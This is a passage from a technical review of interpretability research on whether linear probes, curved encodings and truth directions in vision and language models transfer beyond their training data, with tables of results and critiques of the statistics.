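The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues allows a direct comparison. Each input has two hidden factors, which together give a point in a square. Fixed random cosine waves convert the point into 256 numbers, and a small MLP turns these into an activation. They trained the MLP to report the factors through a linear readout, once with weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) and once without, and left another copy with its random weights. They then fitted new linear probes on points in a disc covering about half the square and tested them on points in the rest of the square.

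| Network, 1,024 units wide | Forward R² | Reverse R² | R² outside the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

Weight decay probably changes the geometry because it penalizes large weights, which a readout needs to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. But this change barely affected extrapolation. Narrow untrained networks extrapolated worse than trained ones, but wider untrained networks did nearly as well, even though the factors still explained only about a fifth of their variance. These results weaken the case that probes extrapolate because the linear code is dominant.

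The test was also fairly easy because the MLP had been trained on the whole square. It had already learned a readout that worked outside the disc, and the new probes only had to recover it from half the range. A network trained only inside the disc might behave differently.

### The same scenes in two styles

To test a harder shift, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawings of four people and two animals. The same list of positions can generate either an underwater scene with a dolphin and a turtle or a western scene with two horses. The researchers fitted linear probes for the 12 position coordinates on activations from DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images.

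Within one style, predicted and true positions had an average correlation of 0.91. When the researchers applied the probes to the other style, the correlation fell to 0.65. For an untrained copy of DINOv3, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Training therefore raised the correlation by about 0.4 both within and across styles, which Kutluozen and colleagues take as evidence that DINOv3 has position directions that partly carry over to a new style. But squaring the correlations suggests that even a well-scaled prediction would explain only about 42% of the variance in the new style, compared with 83% in the old one.

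The strength of the probe's penalty on large weights also mattered, and the setting that worked best on the original style did not transfer best to other styles. A revised procedure, which differed mainly in tuning this penalty on data from the original style, raised R² within a style from 0.82 to 0.93 but lowered the correlation across styles from 0.65 to 0.57.

Correlation also ignores the scale of the predictions, which was wrong in the new style. Without any adjustment, the transfer R² for DINOv3 was −58.8, which means that the average squared error was almost 60 times the variance of the true positions. A probe can score this badly and still partly track position. For example, R² would be close to this if the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the true positions but were spread about eight times too widely. When Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions using labelled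 examples from the new style, R² rose to 0.16 or 0.31, depending on which style the probe came from. The untrained network reached only 0.01 or 0.02. As with the medical probes' thresholds, the probe's direction transferred better than the values it predicted, and correcting those values required labels from the new setting.

The researchers repeated the test on other networks. If a dominant linear code helped probes transfer, networks with a higher reverse R² should have a higher correlation across styles.

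| Network | Reverse R² | Correlation across styles, trained | Correlation across styles, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Networks with higher reverse scores do not consistently transfer better. The large DINOv3 has one of the lowest reverse scores and transfers best, while ResNet-50 has the highest reverse score and transfers poorly. Seven networks are too few to rule out a relationship, and they differ in many other ways. An untrained CLIP transferred nearly as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its trained version, which complicates the claim that training produces directions that work across styles.

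Position may be too easy a factor. A linear probe on the raw pixels of shrunken SVG-World images recovered positions with an R² of 0.995 within a style, which was higher than the R² for any of the networks.

An earlier benchmark of cartoon faces tested factors outside their training range, with mixed results. For face radius, the R² outside that range was 0.96 with DINOv3 and 0.20 with an untrained copy of the same network. For skin hue, which is circular (0° and 360° are the same hue), it was negative with both. For skin saturation, the untrained network did better in every test.

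### Learning from a few combinations

Kutluozen and colleagues also withheld half the combinations of two factors from their probes' training data, in a checkerboard pattern that kept every individual value in the data. On 3D Shapes, MPI3D and dSprites (a set of simple flat shapes), DINOv3's R² on the missing combinations was within 0.01 of its score on ordinary test data. Geometry again made little difference. On 3D Shapes, the factors explained 67% of the variance in an untrained network and 11% in the trained one, but R² on the missing combinations was 0.96 and 0.95, respectively.

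In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) consider two concepts with n values each, such as colour and shape. They prove that if a model represents each combination as the sum of its concepts' vectors, training on two combinations per value can be enough to classify all the rest.

The proof works by subtraction. If colour and shape add, then in activation space

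green square = red square + green circle − red circle

because the red and circle vectors cancel. Three known combinations therefore determine a fourth. With three colours and three shapes, the training combinations could be red square, red circle, green circle, green triangle, blue triangle and blue square. Each shares a value with the next, and the last shares "square" with the first, so they form a ring. Adding and subtracting along the ring gives every missing combination.

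One combination per value would not be enough, because each colour would always come with the same shape. Two per value can also fail if the combinations form separate blocks, which the ring prevents. For example, red and green might appear only on squares and circles, while blue and yellow appear only on triangles and stars.

The proof then solves for the individual colour and shape vectors. The paper describes the ring's 2n equations as independent, although one of them follows from the others. Requiring each concept's vectors to average to zero supplies the missing constraint. Finally, a colour probe must be unaffected by shape. The proof assumes that the vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, which guarantees that such a probe exists. Superposition can break this assumption.

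To see how closely pretrained models meet these conditions, Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify unseen combinations. On each of four datasets, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept, but accuracy was lower on others. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape, scale and orientation. The models seem to encode some pairs of concepts almost additively and others much less so.

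When the code is only partly additive, a nonlinear probe can do better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 93% of the combinations in a dataset of irregular coloured shapes. With DINOv2, a linear probe reached 86% accuracy and an MLP reached 95%. With CLIP, they reached 76% and 84%. When the probes were trained on only 25% of the combinations, the MLP's advantage shrank to two or three percentage points. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the researchers generally chose the stage of training that scored best on the test data.

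The result differed under another kind of shift, where a linear probe did better than an MLP on one measure and about the same on another. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) probed networks trained to predict how simulated fluids move. In one turbulent system, it tested probes for total energy on nine simulations whose physical settings lay outside the training range. The linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy, compared with 0.72 for the MLP's, but the average percentage errors were almost identical, at 36.9% for the linear probe and 37.2% for the MLP.

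### How additive codes arise

The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch suggest that additive codes come from training on varied combinations of concepts. When training covered six of the nine combinations of two concepts with three values each, accuracy was near 100% on those six, but digit recognition on coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78% on the other three. Adding new combinations to the training data helped, while adding up to four times as many images of the same combinations made little difference.

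When training included less than about 10% of the combinations, even a linear probe trained on balanced data recovered the concepts poorly. With 25–75% of the combinations, such a probe reached 100% accuracy, while the network's accuracy on new combinations was 60–80%. With more than 75%, sums of concept vectors explained more than 80% of the variance, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most datasets. The concepts therefore became linearly decodable at lower training coverage than they became additive. Additivity and generalisation rose together, but the variety of training data could have caused both.

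*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, when each concept has two values, a system that meets the paper's definition of generalisation must encode the concepts additively, with the vectors of different concepts at right angles. The definition requires correct answers on every combination of concept values. It also requires a probe to assign exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on.

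The theorem's conclusion depends largely on this second requirement, because the best-separating boundary can stay fixed across so many training sets only if changing one concept never affects the score for another. The theorem would not cover a system that always answered correctly but became slightly less confident with some training sets. The result therefore shows that additivity is necessary for perfectly stable generalisation, but not that it is necessary for generalisation in the usual sense.

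Real models are only partly additive. In CLIP, DINO and a similar family called SigLIP, sums of concept vectors explained 40–60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models in which these sums explained more of the variance were also more accurate on combinations missing from the probe's training data. This is the best evidence here that additivity and compositional generalisation are related, although better-trained models might simply score higher on both.

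### Whether visually unlike images share a direction

A probe fitted on one kind of image can work on another only if the concept's directions in the two are similar enough. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) turn this into a formula. Suppose a probe learns to separate squares from circles using only red objects, and a researcher then applies it to blue ones, with the threshold recentred for blue. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is about

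Φ(−αd/2σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle is d, the spread of blue scores along the probe is σ, and α is the cosine of the angle between the shape directions for red and blue objects. If d/2σ is 2, the error rate is 2% when the directions are identical, 16% when α is 0.5 and 34% when α is 0.2. Greater separation can compensate for poor alignment: if d/2σ is 10, an α of 0.2 gives an error rate of only 2%.

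In the case Yang and colleagues analyse, the exclusive-or of shape and colour causes the loss of alignment. They show that α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the strength of the exclusive-or component divided by that of the shape component. In the earlier example, where the exclusive-or vector is 0.3 times as long as the concept's vector, ν is 0.09 and α is 0.83. In a network they trained on 3D Shapes, α levelled off well below 1.

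Sonthalia and colleagues measured this kind of alignment in 46 vision models for ten concept changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty, and young to old. They grouped the images by subject or style. For two to three, the groups were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each group, they matched each image of two with a similar image of three, subtracted the activations, and averaged the differences to get the group's direction. They then compared this direction with individual differences from the same group and from other groups, and with differences between randomly chosen images.

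Within a group, the direction matched new pairs better than random pairs in 99.1% of tests. Between groups, it did so in only 52.2%. The rate depended heavily on the concept:

| Change | Tests between groups that beat the random baseline |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

The researchers suggest that directions transfer more readily when the visual evidence stays similar. Old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, and a sketch of a horse has the same shape as a photograph of one, but three fingers look little like a handwritten "3".

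Beating a random baseline is also a weak test. For the change from two to three in CLIP, every comparison between groups beat the baseline, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within groups. The cosines within groups are well below 1 partly because the matched images also differ in details such as handwriting. Dividing by the cosine within a group roughly corrects for this. The direction from fingers had an average cosine of 0.23 with differences between handwritten digits, and the digits' own direction had 0.66, so the cosine between the two directions is about 0.35. If d/2σ is 2, the formula from Yang and colleagues gives an error rate of about 24%, so the transfer would be useful but unreliable.

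For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within groups also tended to have more consistent directions between groups. For the three changes that the researchers plot, probes from one group were more accurate on other groups when the model's directions agreed better. The probes still needed some new labels, because the researchers set the threshold using five labelled images of each class from the new group.

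### Why language models may differ

Some of these findings seem to extend to language models. Yang and colleagues found that, in both DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, a concept's directions agree better across contexts just before a nonlinearity than just after it, and they used this to make linear probes generalise better. But most of the tests depend on conditions that language models do not meet.

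In the tests on DINOv3 and CLIP, researchers withheld combinations from the probe but could not control what the models had been trained on. They could control both the probe's data and the model's data only with the networks trained from scratch. Doing the same for a large language model would mean removing from its training data every text that combines two concepts, which is impractical even if the concepts are easy to name.

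Accurate probes for position give little reason to expect accurate probes for truth or lying. Position, size and colour are visible in the image, and some are easy to read from raw pixels. But whether a statement is true usually depends on facts outside the text, and whether a speaker is lying depends on what the speaker believes.

The 2026 theorem by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh covers models that always give the same image the same activation. In a language model, the activation for a sentence changes with the prompt and the conversation before it. Tests on separate images have no such context, so they also cannot reveal a direction that reverses halfway through a conversation.

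Language may also make a shared direction easier to learn. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that the phrases "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" both contain the number, whereas pictures of the two have no such common element. The 52.2% figure may therefore understate how often language models share a direction across topics. Language's advantage may be much smaller for concepts that text rarely names, such as a writer's intention to deceive.

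## Concepts encoded along curves and by other nonlinear means

Suppose a network stores compass headings on a circle, as in the earlier example, and a researcher fits a linear probe to headings between −30° and 30°. The probe is nearly right in that range but gives 59° for a heading of 90° and 29° for a heading of 150°. The arctangent, which computes the angle from the cosine and the sine, is right for every heading because its form matches the encoding.

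To use the arctangent, the researcher has to know that the encoding is a circle and find both of its axes in an activation of several thousand numbers. If the angles all lie between −30° and 30°, noise in the activations makes the cosine axis much harder to find than the sine axis, because the cosine varies only about a seventh as much.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the best-known curved encodings in language models, which are rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). They grouped a sparse autoencoder's vectors by direction and looked at the part of the activation that each group reconstructed. The days of the week formed a ring in calendar order in one group, and the months did in another.

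To test whether models use the rings, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's position on the ring and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the same rings but cannot calculate with them. It answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

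Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the ring. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that carries the sum from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month. The ring was present at the token naming the month, but at the final token, where the addition happens, it appeared only several layers later. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Engels and colleagues changed the starting day, not the calculation that follows.

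Later work also questioned whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the ring tracked time within the day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated this test in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave, whereas moving it along a time-of-day direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, with almost none in the arcs between them. A smooth curve through known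 values may therefore not represent anything between them, let alone beyond them.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers combine a straight code with a circular one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term is a straight line that tracks size. Each cosine and sine pair is a circle, and the circle with period 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it tracks the units digit. With one circle the shape is a helix, like a coiled spring, and with four it is a higher-dimensional version of one.

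They tested this by giving GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. This raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the right number's real activation and 3.09 for a prediction from a polynomial in the number. The researchers propose that the model adds two numbers, a and b, by rotating the helix's circles, since the angles for a and b sum to the angle for a + b, but they could not isolate the step that does this.

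Precision may explain why models don't encode numbers only along a line. On a line from 0 to 99, neighbouring numbers are only a hundredth of the range apart, so a little noise turns 57 into 58. On the circle with period 10, they are always 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule. The same problem affects xVal, a scheme that represents every number by scaling a single vector. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) notes that xVal can encode only a very limited range of numbers with limited precision.

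### Counting the characters in a line

A linear probe can be very accurate on a strongly curved encoding. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to describe.

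Removing those six dimensions from an early layer substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, the researchers also replaced the position in these six dimensions with the average position for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions show that the model uses the curve's subspace.

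The bends help the model detect when a line is nearly full. The model stores the line width on a second curve, and some of its attention heads, the components that compare tokens, rotate one curve against the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest near the end of the line. If both values were stored along straight lines, the comparison could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking at the right place. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary is enough to decide whether the word fits. A classifier using that boundary had an AUROC of 0.91.

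### Codes that use length instead of direction

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep updating a single activation. The smallest ones, with activations of 48 or 64 numbers, represented a token with a vector that had the same direction wherever the token occurred and a length that encoded its position.

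A small example shows why a linear probe fails here. Token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has the vector (0, 1), and the network shrinks the second token's vector to a tenth of its length.

| Sequence | Activation | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | A |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B |

The four points lie on a straight line, and the second token alternates between A and B along it, so no single linear boundary separates A from B. The second token can still be read in two steps, by using the larger coordinate to identify the first token and then subtracting that token's vector, which leaves the second.

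The real networks behaved the same way. For those with 64 numbers, linear probes and MLPs both failed to read the whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed each token before reading the next was 98% accurate.

The code that Csordás and colleagues call nonlinear is additive by the definitions used so far. In the table, changing the second token from B to A adds (0.1, −0.1), whatever the first token is. Their successful intervention also added a fixed vector for each position and pair of tokens, and the small networks repeated the altered sequence correctly 83% to 87% of the time. Interventions that assumed a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, succeeded at most 1% of the time. A fixed vector can therefore change a concept reliably even when neither a linear probe nor an ordinary MLP can read it.

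Networks with 512 or more numbers in their hidden state did use a separate subspace for each position. Nobody has shown that large language models use the length-based code. It suits reading a sequence in order, but Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it could not serve as general-purpose storage.

### Whether a circle is linear after all

A circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace, so some researchers regard circular codes as linear. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, discussed this in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). According to Csordás and colleagues, he considers it more important to the linear representation hypothesis that features are directions than that each is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accept that their rings are linear in this sense and call them nonlinear only because no single dimension encodes the concept.

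The objection holds for extrapolating the coordinates, since linear probes for the cosine and the sine can transfer to a new context under the same conditions as any other linear probe. It fails for the angle, because someone who wants to read the angle or advance it by a fixed amount must also know that the two coordinates form a circle.

The objection is also weaker when the number of dimensions is larger. If a network gave each character count from 1 to 150 its own axis, every count would be linearly decodable, but those axes could not be used to predict how the network would represent 151.

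### Steering along a curve

When researchers steer a model, it matters whether they know the circle or only the plane that contains it. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday does not give Friday. It gives a point at 136°, well outside the circle, that is still closest to Thursday and slightly on Wednesday's side. Rotating by 51° moves any day to the next.

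Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving activations along a curve with moving them in a straight line in Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they averaged the activations for every value and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved from one value to another by each route and scored how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention, with lower scores being better.

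| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the intermediate values in order. On the straight path, it jumped between distant values, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any value of the concept. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when steering the distribution of numbers that a model predicts.

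These results concern interpolation. Both paths start and end at the same known values, and the curve already passes through every value in between. A test of extrapolation would, for example, fit the curve to ages 20 to 60 and try to steer the model to 80. The smooth transitions depend on the layer at which researchers intervene. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes there, but when they steered around the weekday ring at layer 2, the output changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly between days.

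Steering along a curve also requires more knowledge than adding a vector. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods need labelled averages and must be told whether the concept is a cycle or a sequence. Their method learns the geometry without either. It reached the target value on all four of their arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than other methods' only where there were few possible answers.

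### Beyond the fitted range

In GPT-J's number code, the straight component may be less reliable than the circular ones. The direction along which numbers from 0 to 99 vary most is roughly linear in the number's value. When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended the range to 360, values along the main direction of variation jumped sharply at 100, which suggests that the model encodes three-digit numbers differently. A linear probe for size fitted on two-digit numbers might therefore fail at 100. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out across the whole range from 0 to 360, which is consistent with the circles continuing past 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not fit either component below 100 and test it above, so this is only a hint.

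Circular codes have transferred to new contexts. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at several periods. They then used the same directions to overwrite the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours, which the probes had not been trained on, and the answers changed to the predicted values. But the researchers had to make the features ten times their natural size, so the rest of the activation probably also influenced the answer.

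Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, came closest to testing curved codes outside their range. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which month falls a given number of months after another. The starting month's number and the number of months to add summed to at most 96, and the model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. They then trained it on sums up to 24, either with the correct answers or, without any answers, only by pushing the activations for the two numbers towards ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy across all sums rose to 71.9% after training on answers and 73.3% after training on circles.

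Much of the improvement must have been outside the training range. Only 354 of the 1,074 questions have sums of 36 or less. Even if the model trained on answers got all 354 right, it must have answered at least 58% of the other 720 correctly, compared with 8% for guessing.

It is much less clear that the circles caused this gain. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that changed most during training recovered most of the gain. The circles could not have been enough on their own, because all four repeat every 20 months. Adding 17 months and adding 37 months therefore correspond to the same point on every circle, although they lead to different months.

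The line-breaking task gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B also represents the character count on a helix, and the researchers trained it on widths up to 150 characters and tested it on widths up to 300. Training on correct line breaks reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, and training only on the shape of the helix reduced it to 7.3. Copying either improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. In both tasks, the model's behaviour extrapolated, but the experiments did not test whether a probe fitted to the curve would also extrapolate.

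Very few studies compare linear and nonlinear encodings under the same shift, and none of the studies of curves described here do. Wurgaft and colleagues compare straight and curved steering, but only between known values. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix with other shapes, but only for numbers below 100. Todd and colleagues test outside the training range but do not test a linear alternative there. A first step would be to fit a linear probe and a helix to the same activations for lines of up to 100 characters, then test both on longer lines.

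Even that would compare two readouts of one encoding. To compare the encodings themselves, researchers need networks that store the same concept in different ways. The small and large recurrent networks do encode the same sequences differently, but Csordás and colleagues tested them only on the lengths used in training, up to nine tokens.

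## Truth probes across datasets, prompts and conversations

Researchers describe truth as linear in language models more often than any other concept, and they have also tested it the most for transfer. A truth probe usually reads the activation at the last token of a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and scores the statement as true or false. Some probes instead predict whether the model's own answer is right, or whether the model is lying. These three properties are different, but researchers often discuss them all as truth.

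### From one truth direction to two

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that a small MLP could distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Marks and Tegmark then argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) that language models represent truth linearly. According to Mishra and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark found that a difference-of-means direction did as well as a trained classifier, and that intervening along it affected the model's behaviour. Their directions also transferred between topics and sentence structures.

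Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that simply negating statements, as in "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was enough to break the probes. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure with two directions. One separates true from false whatever the wording. The other separates them in affirmative statements but has the opposite sign in negated ones. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth then contributes

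tG + tpP

to the activation, where G is the general direction and P the one that depends on polarity. In affirmative statements this is t(G + P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along G + P. If G and P are at right angles, its score on a negated statement is proportional to t(|G|² − |P|²). The probe works if G is longer, guesses if the two are equal, and gets every answer backwards if P is longer. The product tp is an exclusive-or of truth and negation, so this is the failure that Marks's argument about exclusive-or features predicts.

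Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases in one model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and G about 10%. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 12, the two directions explained about 33% each. In the middle layers, G explained more than P, and the probes transferred well. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional code found there as a stage in the model's processing rather than its final form.

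*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024) compared probing methods on 18 datasets from three earlier projects. Some datasets contained plain statements or yes/no questions. In others, the examples ended with "The probability of the answer being plausible is", which prompts the model to judge the answer. Later work has shown that such wording can change the direction a probe finds.

### Negation in weaker and stronger models

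Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the negation failures on the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, cities and Spanish translations, and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

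They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a nearly useless probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. If the topics were independent, a probe that guessed would pass on at least four of the six about a third of the time, so the results for the middle-sized models show little. Six passes or six failures are stronger evidence, because guessing would produce each only once in 64 attempts. The probes for Llama-2-7B failed on every topic, which suggests that they ranked negated statements backwards, as they would if P were longer than G.

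The choice of layer may explain part of the pattern. Bao and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found G and P equally strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version, so the formula predicts mixed results. A later layer might have passed on all six topics. In Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish translations had a clear best layer. Capability may still matter, but a fair comparison would test every layer of every model.

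Bao and colleagues tried three linear probes and an MLP. The differences between the four were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. The MLP has no advantage here because every training statement is affirmative, so it can't learn how the encoding changes under negation.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could find a truth direction in an untrained network. With random weights in Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Untrained image networks did much better on position and colour, but judging a statement about an animal requires knowledge that the activations contain only after training.

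### Transfer between kinds of truth

Truth directions can be quite general within plain statements of fact. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but the same probes did little better than guessing on some kinds of deliberate lie.

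Other shifts hurt probes more, even when they look smaller. In Mishra and colleagues' medical tests, switching to a different collection of questions hurt probes more than changing the style or the medical specialty, even when both collections consisted of exam questions. Poulis and colleagues varied how many steps a statement takes to check. A probe they trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A linear probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the truth of these statements was linearly decodable, but mostly along a different direction. Performance fell similarly on arithmetic as equations grew from one operation to three, although even probes trained on the harder equations struggled.

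Azizian and colleagues report the most negative results. They labelled Qwen 2.5 7B's own answers as right or wrong on seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the datasets that mainly test factual recall, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 for two of the trivia datasets. Calling such directions orthogonal is an overstatement, because a cosine of 0.3 would already be a substantial overlap. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

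Cosine is also a poor guide to transfer, because it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues replaced it with

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

where wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the test domain, where it is nearly perfect. Any probe whose scores correlate strongly with a nearly perfect one must rank the examples well. The measure therefore helps explain why a transfer failed, but it cannot warn of a failure in advance, because computing it requires labels from the new domain.

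### Whether joint training finds a shared concept

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, it did well on every one, including the lies on which the other probes had failed. They conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on a single domain fails to find them. Azizian and colleagues likewise trained a probe on all seven of their datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because adding together the specialised probes' weights worked about as well.

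Both groups could get these results even if the model had no concept of truth shared across subjects. Suppose it stores the truth of geographical statements as +1 or −1 on one axis and the truth of arithmetical statements on another, and that each axis is zero for the other subject. The probe (1, 1) then classifies statements on both subjects perfectly. But if the model stores the truth of biological statements on a third axis, the probe scores them all zero.

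Only testing on a domain left out of training can distinguish a shared concept from such a patchwork. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially in every case. Even the best weighted combination of the probes from the other six datasets, chosen using labels from the seventh, did worse than a probe trained on the seventh. However, Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues that trained on more than 40 datasets and found robust transfer to new tasks, so six datasets may be too few. Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers may also transfer less well than probes for the truth of statements it reads, although the evidence on truth probes is mixed too. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites an evaluation in which paraphrases and typos were enough to disrupt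 them.

A model can have both general and domain-specific truth directions. Ying and colleagues extracted several orthogonal general directions, the first of which classified statements with at least 85% accuracy in every domain. After removing the general directions from the activations, they could still train probes that were accurate in one domain but close to chance in the others.

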